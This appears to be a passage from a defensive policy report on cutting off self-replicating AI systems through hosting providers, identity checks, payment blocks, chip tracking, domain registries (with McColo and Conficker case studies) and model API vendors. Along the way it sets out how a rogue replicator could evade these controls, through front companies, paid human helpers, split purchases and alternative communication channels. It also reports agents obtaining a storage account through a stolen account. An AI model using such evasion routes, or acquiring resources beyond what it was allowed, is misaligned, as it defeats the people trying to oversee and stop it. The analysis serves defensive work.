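On Saturday, November 15, McColo found a bandwidth reseller that connected it to the network of Telia, a European carrier. Telia cancelled the connection after a few hours. According to the Computer Crime Research Center, the bots sent spam again during that time, and their operators moved data to Russian servers and tried to reprogram the bots to take commands from there. They could do this because the two original carriers had only been able to disconnect McColo's servers, which were still running and intact.

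Spam then recovered over a few months:

- By November 25 it had doubled within a week, according to MessageLabs figures that Prince (2008), in *Spam Levels Creep Back Up 2 Weeks After McColo Shutdown*, reports.
- In the first week of February 2009 it was back at its old level in the data of eleven (2009), a German email security firm.
- Google's figures show full recovery only in the second half of March, as Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009) notes. That is about four months.

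The botnet operators could recover by regaining control of the old bots through new servers, or by infecting new computers with malware that didn't depend on McColo. Spamhaus predicted a wave of new infections because it expected operators to use the second method, and the email security company eleven did see email viruses peak in December, when they sometimes made up a tenth of all email. Many of the control servers had already moved once, coming to McColo from Intercage, another American host that had lost its connections earlier that autumn.

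McColo's disconnection was so effective because the bots needed orders, whereas copies of an AI system that work alone do not. For such a system, McColo's Saturday reconnection through Telia is the more worrying precedent. At 30 to 60 minutes per copy, a weight-based replicator could have moved to another host several times before Telia cut the connection. When a carrier cuts off an uncooperative host, someone also has to gain access to the machines.

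### Takedowns in 2025 and 2026

Krebs on Security (2026) reports that on May 18, 2026, Dutch investigators arrested two men behind the hosting company the.hosting, searched two data centres and seized more than 800 servers. The company told its customers that the data on the servers was lost. A self-replicating AI system with copies on those servers would have lost them, along with any files it had stored only there.

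Aviatrix, a cloud security vendor summarising a report in Dark Reading, says that scanning for victims and building of botnets continued largely unaffected on the rest of the network, because the company kept its core block of IP addresses. The holder of such a block can move it to other servers, and customers' software will still find the service at the same addresses. Withdrawing the addresses is a separate job from seizing the hardware, and a different organisation does it.

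Investigators had more success when the host helped. In another Dutch case, in 2026, a hosting provider learned what its customer was doing and shut down more than 200 servers that controlled a botnet of at least 17 million devices, according to Daily Security Review's *Dutch Police Seize 200+ Servers in 17-Million-Device Botnet Takedown*. The devices would still have needed cleaning, as they did after the McColo shutdown.

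Spamhaus's count of botnet control servers across all networks fell by 30% in the first half of 2026, after two half-years of growth. The count was still growing in the second half of 2025, when a takedown ended CrazyRDP, a large "bulletproof" host in the Netherlands (one that promises customers it will ignore complaints). The totals therefore don't isolate the effect of any single takedown. They are consistent with Spamhaus's observation at the end of 2025 that some large legitimate networks had started to police their customers better, and that abuse was becoming denser at the networks that hadn't.

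### How many chips a system needs

Servers of the ordinary kind are so plentiful that a host can only ever remove its own. GPUs are scarcer, and a weight-based replicator needs enough of them to hold the whole model in memory:

$$N \geq \frac{P \times b + W}{M}$$

$N$ is the number of chips, $P$ the number of parameters, $b$ the bytes that store each parameter, $W$ the working memory for the text being processed, and $M$ the memory of one chip. An H100 has 80 GB, so Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, at 119 GB, fits on two with about 40 GB left for working memory. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each would need 13 H100s for the parameters alone, which in practice means two standard eight-GPU servers. Storing each parameter in half a byte would reduce this to one server, with some loss of quality. At Air and colleagues' prices, one such server costs $20–32 an hour, or roughly $3,400–5,400 a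 week.

Small models depend very little on hosting and compute providers because they can run on consumer hardware. At half a byte per parameter, a 27-billion-parameter model takes up 13.5 GB, and high-end gaming graphics cards have 24 GB of memory or more.

In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security judged that four large providers dominated the market for rented computing infrastructure. That market includes servers of all kinds, and specialised GPU clouds have grown since, so the finding is only a rough guide to the market for AI chips. If those four refused a customer, it would lose access to most of the market. But a small population of copies needs only a few dozen GPUs, and three much smaller firms hosted Air and colleagues' chain of four machines.

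Customers can also rent GPUs from private owners on peer-to-peer markets, where a website matches the two and handles payment. The website can ban a customer and end all of that customer's rentals at once. An owner can unplug their own machine but usually doesn't know what the customer is running on it.

Shops also supply compute. METR estimated in its 2024 threat model that gaming GPUs, which anyone can buy at retail, made up about 10% of the computing power then available for running models. A shop has no control over a card after selling it, which leaves only the electricity supply and internet connection to cut off. The AI system would need a person to collect the hardware and plug it in.

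METR also estimated that rogue agents would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5% of the market for business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as a company's boss or supplier and ask for a payment. At Air and colleagues' prices, each $100 million would rent about 2,900 to 4,600 H100s around the clock for a year, enough to run up to 2,300 copies of the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model. No agent has come close to showing that it could capture that share of the fraud. A system that did would be limited by suppliers' willingness to sell before it ran out of money.

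### Know-your-customer checks

A know-your-customer check for cloud services would require a host to establish who a customer is before providing a server, as banks have long had to do. There is currently no common standard. Companies that commented on the US proposal said that providers collect different information, though normally at least an email address and a means of payment.

The proposal is the most detailed design for such a check. A provider would record each customer's name, postal address, email address, phone number, source of payment and the IP addresses used to manage the account. It would also have to verify foreign customers' identities, with documents or by other means, until it reasonably believed it knew who they were. If the customer is a company, the check would extend to its beneficial owners, the people who substantially control it or own at least a quarter of it.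 Providers would keep the verification records for two years and would need a procedure for customers who fail verification, such as refusing the account or monitoring it more closely.

The check has gaps. Providers would not have to verify customers who appear to be American, and the check leaves out national identification numbers as too burdensome. In AISI's 2025 tests, models could not get past a simulated check that required a selfie and an ID, but a person can pass a real check on a model's behalf.

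Front companies are even harder to detect, because both the company and its director are real. Spamhaus's figures suggest that they are also cheap to set up. The number of botnet control servers registered to the Seychelles rose from 167 to 647 in the second half of 2025, and rogue hosting firms using shell companies there drove the increase. Many of the servers were in other countries.

Someone who steals an account avoids the host's checks on new customers, because the rightful owner already passed them. The agents in the July 2026 incident got their storage account this way. A host can catch this only by watching for changes in how an account is used, such as when one that has run a small website for three years suddenly orders eight GPUs.

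The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that each customer check would take an employee 20 minutes on average, or about $34 at the $102.30 an hour it budgets for its own reviewers. A host would earn that back in under two hours from a customer renting an eight-GPU server, but it would take about seven months of revenue from a $5-a-month virtual server. This is a good reason to check GPU customers thoroughly and the rest less strictly, though stopping agent-file replicators would then fall mostly to the model vendors.

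The estimate for the whole industry ranged from $270,672 to $171.7 million. The low figure covers only a core group of providers, many of which already do most of the work, while the high figure includes the industries that resell their services. The high figure is more than 600 times the low one, mainly because the government knew little about who the resellers were.

Critics also consider identity checks for cloud customers incompatible with privacy rules, as *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes. The paper considers monitoring for unusual computing patterns as an alternative, but doubts that misuse would stand out enough for a provider to notice. For example, a replicated model answering requests on two GPUs looks much like any start-up's chatbot.

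Splitting purchases defeats even an honest check. A customer whom one provider refuses can spread its computing over several others, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) therefore wants cloud companies to share information and to add up what each customer uses:

$$\text{Compute} = \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{active seconds} \times \text{number of chips}$$

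An H100 can do about $2 \times 10^{15}$ eight-bit operations a second, so a copy running on two of them at 40% utilisation does roughly $10^{21}$ in a week. Regulators have discussed a ceiling of $10^{25}$ for training runs, which would take some 10,000 copies running for a week, or 200 running for a year, to reach. The audits would also produce reports only twice a year. That suits their purpose of finding large customers who evade export controls, but a replicator could start and stop renting servers between two reports. The shared platform would be worth borrowing if providers used it to compare payment cards and login keys within hours.

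### The US proposal and what became of it

The January 2024 identity-check proposal rests on two presidential orders. One, from January 2021, told the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign customers of US infrastructure providers. The other, from October 2023, added duties for foreign resellers and a requirement to report on foreign customers who train large AI models. The proposal defined infrastructure broadly, including free trials, proxy services and companies that answer DNS queries, but not the sale of domain names. It also left out foreign subsidiaries of US providers.

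Comments closed in April 2024, and the proposal never became a rule. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reseller duties and the training reports but not for the identity checks. A March 2025 copy of *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists the proposal as not enacted. A year later, *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, from VOVE ID, a company that sells identity checks, still described the final version as forthcoming. Some of the literature, such as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, wrongly treats the requirements as already imposed.

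A bill drafted in January (U.S. Congress, 2026) would oblige the Commerce Department to require the checks. US cloud companies are also generally not allowed to give customers' records to the government on their own initiative, according to *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026). The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June, would let them report suspected misuse by customers associated with US adversaries. It would not clearly cover a replicator without any foreign connection.

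In November 2026 the Commerce Department introduced customer checks through export controls, though for a different purpose. The new rule aims to stop companies from China and other countries under US arms embargoes from renting chips abroad that they are not allowed to buy. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that chip suppliers now need to know whom a foreign data centre serves. If the data centre won't or can't tell them, the rule treats the supplier as knowing of a violation. The checks must also cover ownership. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the licence requirement applies even when someone else uses the remote access to train or supply models for the companies the rule targets.

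The threshold is so high that the rule is nearly irrelevant to a small replicator. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* calculates it as 758 H100s, or 334 of the newer B200s. At two H100s per copy, a system could run 378 copies without crossing the threshold, even if its front company were Chinese. The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States. Still, foreign data centres that want American chips will now have to collect names and owners, and those records would help an investigator who has an address and a time.

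WilmerHale's lawyers doubt that the Commerce Department has the authority for all of this. The department supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have granted such authority, but the bill has not become law.

### Payment

If a host can't be sure who its customer is, another party may still be able to block the customer's payments, but this works slowly. A copy that costs $5–8 an hour and has $1,000 in prepaid credit can run for five to eight more days, and one billed monthly may have longer. The system could also keep growing in the meantime if it had other money, so blocking payments is better suited to preventing renewals than to stopping copies that are already running.

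The bank that issued a card can also help find the other hosts a system uses, because it sees every merchant that has charged the card, while a host sees only its own customers. If a system uses one card at four hosts, the bank can identify all four. If the card is stolen, its owner's dispute of the charge may be enough to expose the system, though by then the server may have been running for weeks.

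Cryptocurrency payments don't need a bank, but some cryptocurrencies still depend on a company. A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency whose issuer promises to redeem each token for a fixed amount, usually a dollar. Tether and Circle, which issue the two largest stablecoins, can freeze the tokens at a particular address so that they can't be moved. Bitcoin has no issuer that could do this.

Police already seize money and servers together. In March 2026, authorities from eight countries acted against SocksEscort, a service that sold access to hijacked routers. They froze $3.5 million in cryptocurrency and seized 34 domains and 23 servers, according to Particle.news' *Global Takedown Disrupts SocksEscort Proxy Botnet in Operation Lightning*. Eurojust's *Servers used for cybercrime around the world taken down* (2026) adds that the people who ran the service are suspected of hosting its payment platform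 too. If they did, they avoided relying on an outside payment company that could refuse them, and were exposed only where money left the platform.

### Knowing where the chips are

If somebody bought GPUs and put them in an office, there may be no hosting provider whose records could help. Several researchers have proposed tracking the chips themselves.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global registry of chips, identity checks on buyers and verification of a chip's location after the sale. One way to verify location is to time a signal. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, which the chip signs with a built-in key and sends back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the challenge was sent comes from at most 1,000 km away. Using several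 servers can narrow down the chip's region but not its street.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates the readiness of measures for tracking and controlling AI hardware. It gives a "high" rating, meaning that no technological hurdle remains, to tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors and to regular inspections of data centres. It gives a "low" rating, meaning that no working prototype exists, to location tracking built into chips and to controls on consumer hardware. The measures are therefore least developed for the cards that a system could buy in a shop. A chip's location also doesn't reveal what runs on it, so even a complete registry would only narrow down which owners to contact.

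### Could a system keep paying for compute?

People who study rogue AI disagree about how much these measures would achieve. On one view, it is hard to stop a system from getting money but easy to stop it from paying for compute. Fraud can succeed from anywhere against millions of possible victims. To rent GPUs, however, a system has to return repeatedly to a limited number of companies with a name and a means of payment, and the more it rents, the more of those companies have a chance to notice it. Not every company has to be convinced that the system is dangerous, because pressure from the few large card networks can change what merchants will accept.

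The system could use someone else's name by paying people to open accounts or to found a start-up that buys GPUs. METR thought that getting past basic identity checks with shell companies probably wouldn't be hard. Some legal scholars argue that American law allows a limited liability company to exist without any human member, in which case software could hold one. A host that investigated such a customer would find valid papers and paid invoices.

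Both views are plausible, depending on the number of copies. Forty copies of the larger Qwen model need 80 H100s, which cost about $34,000–54,000 a week. A handful of front companies could rent these from several cloud providers, and current identity checks probably wouldn't detect them. Four thousand copies need 8,000 H100s, at $3.4–5.4 million a week. Few suppliers have that much free capacity, and those that do tend to require a long contract and a conversation with someone in charge before renting it to an unknown company.

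Human helpers also make the system easier to investigate. Someone who opened an account for a stranger online, without knowing its purpose, has no reason to protect the stranger from the police. That person may also know of other accounts used for the same job that the host could not have identified from its own records.

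## Domain registries and registrars

A front company may rent servers from four hosts but give every copy of the AI system on them the same domain name as a meeting point. If a registrar or registry withdraws that name, the copies keep running but lose contact with each other and with any operator, no matter who hosts them.

### From a name to a machine

When a copy looks up example.com, this happens:

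1. The copy sends the name to a resolver, a server that does look-ups for others. The copy's host or internet provider usually runs one.
2. The resolver queries a root server, which refers it to the registry for .com, a company called Verisign.
3. Verisign's servers find the name in the zone file, the registry's published list, and refer the resolver to the name server for example.com.
4. The name server returns the numerical address of the machine. Some domain owners run this server themselves, but many leave it to their registrar or a DNS company.
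5. The copy connects to the address, and the domain name system plays no further part.

The registrar can break this chain at step 3 by changing the name's entry in the registry's database, and the registry can change it directly. Because resolvers store earlier answers, some copies may still find the machine for hours, or even a day or two, after the change.

| Action | Where a look-up then leads | What else changes |
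|---|---|---|
| Suspend the name | Nowhere, because the registry stops publishing it | The owner keeps the registration and can ask for the name back |
| Transfer the name | Wherever the new holder chooses | The old owner can no longer switch it back on |
| Point it to a sinkhole | To a server that defenders run | Defenders see which machines call in |
| Block its registration in advance | Nowhere | The operator never gets the name, but defenders have to predict it |

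Suspending a domain is the simplest action for a registrar, but if defenders have a server ready, they learn much more by redirecting the copies to it.

### What a sinkhole reveals

A sinkhole records the IP address of every machine that contacts it and the time of each contact. The address can be traced to a hosting company or internet provider, and usually to a country. For a replicator on rented servers, the log would show which hosting companies to contact and provide the evidence each one needs. The log would miss any copy that had stopped looking up the domain name.

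Counting infected machines is harder than locating them. Fifty office computers may share one address, while a home computer may get a new address every day and be counted thirty times in a month. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, estimates that the Conficker worm infected five to thirteen million computers behind about six million addresses. A rough count can still correct a bad estimate. After defenders took over the Beebone botnet's domain names, their sinkholes recorded more than 35,000 infected machines, nearly triple the original estimate, according to eWeek's *Joint International Effort Disrupts Beebone Botnet*.

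### Conficker

The Conficker worm began infecting Windows computers on November 21, 2008, four weeks after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw it used. Earlier botnets mostly relied on a few dozen fixed domain names, but Conficker used a formula to generate 250 new names every day under .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz. Every infected machine computed the same list and tried the names every three hours. The worm's author had to register only one of them to send the machines new code.

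Researchers soon worked out the formula and could compute future lists. After the McColo shutdown, the security company FireEye had already tried registering the domain names that Srizbi, one of the stranded botnets, would look for next. This kept the operators out for about two weeks, until FireEye could no longer afford the registrations.

The same could have happened with Conficker. Version B, released on December 29, used its own list of 250 domain names a day and added the endings .cn, .ws and .cc. Support Intelligence, a security company, was registering 500 names a day at its own expense. CircleID's *The Story of Conficker and Industry Response* (2009) puts the cost of buying that many names commercially at thousands of dollars a day, for an indefinite period.

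A registry can block a domain name without buying it. On February 3, 2009, people from Microsoft, the FBI and several research groups met in Atlanta with ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the domain name system, and with Verisign, Afilias and Neustar, which ran the five domain endings Conficker originally used. The registries agreed to block the names, and ICANN waived its fees. China's registry joined soon afterwards. This coalition became the Conficker Working Group. When Microsoft announced it on February 12, the group had registered every Conficker name for the next ten days. According to Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 2* (2009), Conficker's operators had registered some earlier names before the group could.

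Conficker's author reacted within days. On February 16, a variant appeared that could receive updates without a domain. By March 4, researchers had found version C, which would generate 50,000 domain names a day from April 1, under at least 110 domain endings. According to SecurityWeek, 103 of these were country codes, such as .in for India and .fr for France.

The group now had less than four weeks to recruit registries in about a hundred countries. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), a reconstruction of the effort written for ICANN, reports that ICANN had never tried to reach all of them in an emergency and that some of its contact details were wrong. The group sent each registry a briefing and a list of the names under that registry's domain. Most agreed to help. A few answered that their national rules didn't allow it, and others wanted a court order first. Conficker generated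 a new list every day, so waiting even one day for a judge would leave all of that day's names available to register.

Some of the generated domain names already had owners. Infected machines were due to contact a Southwest Airlines domain on March 13, and millions of them could have overwhelmed the airline's website. The airline redirected the domain to a sinkhole in time. Registrars took down a few legitimate sites by mistake, but the group restored them quickly.

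April 1 passed quietly. The Rendon Group writes that the working group had blocked all the names, which is hard to square with its own account of registries that refused. There were other gaps as well:

- On March 10 and 17 the group missed one name each through human error, while it was still dealing with the short lists. More machines running the older versions upgraded to version C on those days. Nearly a million upgraded in all.
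- A week after April 1, the author sent out another version through direct links between infected machines, without using any domain.
- Some country-code registries later withdrew because of the work and the legal uncertainty.

Nearly all of the fifteen people the Rendon Group interviewed thought the working group had kept the author from gaining control of the botnet. All fifteen belonged to the working group, so they were judging their own work. The author may also have lost interest or been scared off by the publicity. But the older versions could update only through domains and local networks, and there is no sign that the author ever regained control of the millions of machines still running them.

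Those machines stayed infected because blocking a domain name doesn't remove the worm from a computer. Conficker had switched off Windows updates and security software on the machines it infected. Many owners had pirated copies of Windows and didn't install fixes, and an infected USB stick could reinfect a cleaned machine. The defenders also couldn't use their sinkholes to make the worm delete itself, because it accepted only code that carried its author's cryptographic signature. The group didn't form a clean-up team until after April 1, and its members later wished they had worked more closely with internet providers from the start.

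About seven million systems were still infected with Conficker in October 2009. *Conficker worm*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, gives about 400,000 infections for 2015 and an estimated 500,000 for 2019. These figures may come from different counting methods, but the worm almost certainly outlived the campaign against it by ten years.

### How much of the list defenders must block

Suppose a daily list has $N$ names, each infected machine tries $k$ of them at random, and defenders fail to block $m$ names, all of which the operator registers. The chance that a given machine finds the operator that day is about

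$$P \approx 1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right)^m$$

The first two versions of Conficker tried every name on their lists, so $k = N$ and one unblocked name was enough to reach every infected machine that was online. Blocking 249 of 250 names (99.6%) would not have cut off any of those machines.

Machines with version C tried 500 of 50,000 names, so each open name had a 1% chance of being on a given machine's list:

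| Names left open | Share of the list blocked | Machines reached in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.998% | 1% |
| 69 | 99.86% | 50% |
| 455 | 99.1% | 99% |

If the names were spread evenly over 110 domain endings, each registry had about 455 of them. If a single registry had refused to help, the operator could still have reached almost the whole botnet through that registry's names. Reaching half the machines would have taken only 69 names, which would have cost $690 a day at $10 a name.

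Even one open name would have mattered more than the table suggests. One per cent of a million machines is 10,000, and these could have passed an update to others over their direct links. In practice, defenders had to block every name in both cases. Piscitello concludes that blocking lists of names doesn't scale, because a malware author can easily lengthen the list, which adds work for every registry.

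### Where blocked customers go

Registries can also make names harder to buy. *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention* (Liu, Levchenko and colleagues, 2011) measured what happened when China's registry did this. For much of 2007 and 2008, a .cn name cost one yuan, about 15 US cents, and spammers bought them in bulk. On December 14, 2009, the registry began requiring paper documents, and the lowest price rose to about $10.

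The researchers collected the names that appeared in three feeds of spam between November 2009 and March 2010, and looked up the registration dates of a random 1,000. Within days, spammers had almost stopped registering .cn names. They moved to Russia's .ru, where their registrations climbed to the old .cn level from mid-January. They kept using their old .cn names in spam for another six weeks. The total amount of spam didn't change.

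Liu and colleagues also studied eNom, a large registrar that agreed in September 2010 to act against illegal online pharmacies with the help of LegitScript, a company that checks them. Out of 14,286 .com pharmacy names advertised in spam, 1,223 were registered through eNom. By late January 2011 these had met the following fates:

| Outcome | Names | Share |
|---|---|---|
| eNom suspended the name | 825 | 67% |
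| Still active at eNom | 190 | 16% |
| Moved to another registrar | 151 | 12% |
| No longer in the .com zone file | 57 | 5% |

A hundred of the 151 went to one registrar, Realtime, within three days in October. The 67% probably overstates what the agreement achieved, because 47% of the pharmacy names at other registrars also disappeared before they expired. Most of eNom's suspensions came on December 22, three months after the agreement. An earlier study of the Storm botnet found that spammers advertised a name for less than six days on average, so many owners had probably finished with their names by then.

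Displacement to new domains should be slower for a botnet or replicator than for spam, provided that defenders find all the domains its copies are set to contact. A spammer who loses a domain can put a new one in the next email, but copies of a replicator that have only the old domain can't receive the new one without another channel.

### How complete takedowns are

Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues (2013), in *Beheading Hydras*, tested whether defenders do find all the names. They used passive DNS data, a record of which names had led to which addresses, from a large North American internet provider. Starting with the names in a takedown, they looked for others that had pointed to the same machines in the week before. They then compared the traffic of the two groups over the 14 days around the takedown:

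$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{median daily look-ups of the related names}}{\text{median daily look-ups of the names taken down}}$$

A ratio well above 1 suggests that the takedown missed important names. The results for three Microsoft takedowns were:

| Takedown | Related names that known malware used | Related names with a bad reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Kelihos (2011) | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Zeus (2012) | 0.6 | 2.2 |
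| 3322.org (2012) | 13.8 | 19.0 |

The left column is the better measure of a takedown's success, because the names on the right may belong to other criminals who used the same servers. Nadji and colleagues nevertheless take the high figure for Kelihos as a sign that the takedown missed other malicious names on the same servers. By the left column's measure, Microsoft did well against Kelihos and reasonably well against Zeus. In the 3322.org case, it took over only names ending in 3322.org, and most of the traffic to related malware names went to names with other endings.

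A complete list of domain names wasn't always enough to shut down a botnet. Kelihos's malware could fall back on direct links between machines, and new variants appeared soon after the takedown. In the Zeus case, Microsoft's sinkhole drew traffic away from one that other defenders were already running. Nadji and colleagues also recall that after the 2009 takedown of Mariposa, a botnet of about 600,000 machines, its operators bribed a registrar to give them their domain names back.

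Nadji and colleagues examined 45 botnets that were active in April 2013. They ran the malware while simulating the loss of its usual names and addresses, to see what it would do instead. Two botnets generated new names and one used direct links. The other 42 had no backup or only a limited set of further names, so defenders could probably have disabled them through the domain name system alone. Nobody tested this prediction by taking down all 42. It also assumes that the software can do only what its author programmed, whereas an AI agent that can't reach its meeting point might look for another channel by itself.

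### ICANN's abuse rules

Since April 5, 2024, ICANN's contracts have required registrars, and the registries of generic domains such as .com, to act promptly when they have actionable evidence that someone is using a domain name for DNS abuse. Evidence is actionable if it lets them reasonably determine that the abuse is happening. ICANN's *Issue Report on DNS Abuse Mitigation* (2025) defines DNS abuse as malware, botnets, phishing, pharming (secretly redirecting people to fake sites), and spam that delivers any of these.

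A replicator that breaks into computers would count as malware or a botnet. One that rents its servers might not, because it hasn't infected anyone's machine. A registrar could still suspend the replicator's domain name under the registrar's own terms of service, but it could plausibly argue that ICANN's contract doesn't require it to.

The contracts also leave practical gaps. A registrar that finds one malicious name doesn't have to check the customer's others. New customers can often register names in bulk through an API. And if malware generates names under many top-level domains, investigators still have to contact each registry separately. ICANN drew up a plan for a central response team after Conficker, but fifteen years later an ICANN report found no hub that could send lists of these names to everyone.

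Country-code domains, including .cn, .ru and Anguilla's .ai, fall outside these duties. Most of their registries have no such contract with ICANN and follow local law and their own policies. Some act quickly, as China's did against Conficker, but ICANN can't force them to act.

ICANN's enforcement figures have grown since the duties began:

| Period from April 5, 2024 | Investigations | Names suspended or otherwise dealt with |
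|---|---|---|
| To October 5, 2024 | 192 | More than 2,700 |
| To December 5, 2025 | 463 | – |
| To April 5, 2026 | Nearly 530 | More than 25,000 |

The figures come from ICANN, through a staff briefing in its *Contractual Compliance Update* (2026) and *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement* (2026), a summary of ICANN's announcement by the registrar NiceNIC. The two-year total of 25,000 names is half the number that Conficker's version C generated in a day.

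Registrars deal with far more names without ICANN's involvement. NiceNIC (2026) reports that in April 2026 it received complaints about 10,314 names, paused 8,160 of them and later restored 350. Its average response took two days, which is respectable for phishing complaints but slow against a system that can make a new copy in an hour.

Investigators should send their evidence to the registrar or registry first, because complaining to ICANN is rarely a shortcut. ICANN closed about 14,000 abuse complaints between July 2025 and June 2026, 97% of them as invalid (ICANN, 2026). Excluding May, which had a burst of 6,000 invalid complaints, the share was 95%. A complaint can be invalid even if the domain is harmful, because ICANN checks only whether the complaint is within its remit and whether the registrar did its duty.

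Abuse is also concentrated at a few registrars. Interisle, a consultancy, told ICANN's committee of governments in June 2026 that about one in five new registrations was tied to abuse, and that the share at one registrar was 88%. Stricter rules for all generic domains would apply to such registrars, but Liu and colleagues' results suggest that some of the registrars' customers would move to country-code domains.

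The *DNSAM PDP 1 Initial Report* (August 2026) from the GNSO, the ICANN body that makes policy for generic domains, proposes requiring a registrar with evidence against one name to look for associated names, such as others under the same account. Names hijacked from innocent owners wouldn't trigger this check. Registrars would only have to search their own customers, so if an operator spread its names evenly across five registrars and one of them acted, the operator could keep the other four-fifths until someone reported those too.

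ICANN's *At-Large Workspace on DNS Abuse Mitigation PDP 1* (2026) schedules the final report for September 2027, and the new duty could take effect only after ICANN's board approves it. Work on bulk registration is to follow. For generated names, ICANN's staff preferred voluntary good practice to a binding rule for now. Governments asked again in June 2026 for central coordination, according to GAC's *DNS Abuse Mitigation* (2026). Governments also want to revisit the 15 days registrars have to verify a new customer's contact details, by which time a replicator could be finished with a name.

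In April, ICANN's *Proactive DNS Abuse Mitigation Enforcement Framework* (2026) set out a plan to look for registrars and registries that break the existing rules, rather than wait for a complaint or an audit. This could help sooner than the new duties because it needs no change to the contracts.

### Systems that need no domain

A replicator can do without a registrar altogether if its copies communicate in other ways. Other intermediaries can then still act:

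| Channel | Who can act |
|---|---|
| A fixed numerical address | The host of that machine, or the network that connects it |
| A large public platform | The platform, which can remove the account or page |
| Direct links between copies | Each copy's own host or internet provider |
| A record on a public blockchain | Nobody can delete the record, but a company that relays it can refuse to serve the copies, and hosts can isolate them |

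Public platforms are especially convenient for an agent because it can use them without preparation, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. The platform can remove a page within seconds once it identifies the page, but a registrar can block that page only by taking the whole site offline for everyone else.

In April 2009, machines infected with Conficker passed an update directly to each other, so no registrar could have stopped it. Internet providers could still have cut the machines off or warned their owners. They could have found those running the new version, Conficker C, through sinkhole records, because these machines also kept looking up their daily domain names. The sinkholes' count of machines with version C fell from more than a million IP addresses in April to between 300,000 and 400,000 in early December. Nobody measured how much the providers contributed to that fall.

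## Vendors of model access

An agent-file replicator that loses access to its model can't look for a replacement or anything else, because it needs the model to search. A copy that loses only its domain name can still look for another way to reach the other copies.

Cutting off a self-replicating AI system's model access only works if API vendors revoke all of its keys at about the same time. If one copy out of forty keeps a working key, it can get new keys and send them to the other thirty-nine.

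### What a vendor needs to see

| Action | What the vendor needs to see | What can hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke a key | Which key the copies use | Little, once somebody has found a copy |
| Limit a key's rate | How many calls it makes | Spreading the calls over many keys |
| Close an account | That its owner is responsible | A thief using the owner's key |
| Close linked accounts | Shared payment details, addresses or habits | Relays, throwaway emails and virtual cards |
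| Demand identification | Signs of abuse that justify asking | A real person who passes the check |
| Refuse a request | That the request itself is harmful | A harmless-looking step or a false explanation |

Revoking a key is the simplest way for a vendor to cut off access. Every call includes the key, and a host that has saved a copy's disk and memory can usually find the key there and send it to the vendor. The vendor can also limit the key's call rate without first deciding who is guilty. If forty copies share a key capped at 100 calls a minute, each copy averages 2.5 calls a minute, which slows the system while the vendor investigates.

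Refusing individual requests achieves less, because a self-replicating system's requests to set up servers and copy files can look like the ones developers routinely make. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a similar problem. A network of fake dating apps used Anthropic's model Claude to pose as users' matches, and Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The operator's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single conversation revealed the fraud, so Claude complied in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled.

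A vendor can learn more from linked accounts than from a single account, but it has to find all of them. Anthropic says that Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train its own models on them. When Anthropic banned these accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second set. Anthropic now tries to trace such accounts to one organisation before it acts, instead of banning them one by one. The same approach would make sense against a self-replicating AI, since a partial ban leaves the remaining copies with access to a model and a reason to open more accounts.

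Anthropic can also require customers to prove their identity when it sees signs of resale or of access from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. But a successful check doesn't establish who uses the account afterwards. Anthropic's report describes a criminal who lured people to a fake verification page, let them complete a genuine check with another service, and took over the verified session.

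### Malware with a key inside

In 2025, malware that called commercial models usually carried a hardcoded API key. In *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild*, Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro of SentinelLabs, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, treat this as a basic flaw. They searched a year of files on VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files, for prompts written into the programs and for vendors' keys, which have recognisable formats. They found over 7,000 samples with more than 6,000 different keys.

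Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* points out that most of these samples were not malware. Their developers had left a key in the program. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how common such malware was, but the method did lead the researchers to MalTerminal, possibly the earliest known malware of this kind. A vendor can revoke the key of any program found this way.

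Google's analysts found the PROMPTFLUX malware in June 2025, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025). It tried to copy itself to USB drives and shared network folders. One version asked Google's Gemini model every hour to rewrite the malware's whole source code so that antivirus software wouldn't recognise it. The malware's prompt included an instruction to keep the same API key in each new version, so revoking that key could have stopped the rewriting in every descendant. The copying would have continued because it didn't need a model. Google disabled the accounts and other assets involved while the malware was still experimental.

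APT28, a Russian state hacking group, deployed the malware PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. It was the first malware Google had seen call a language model in a live operation. PROMPTSTEAL probably used stolen tokens to reach Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct through Hugging Face, and it ran whatever commands the model wrote. Hugging Face could revoke the tokens, but anyone with suitable hardware could still run the model because it is open-weight.

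### Keys that operators can replace

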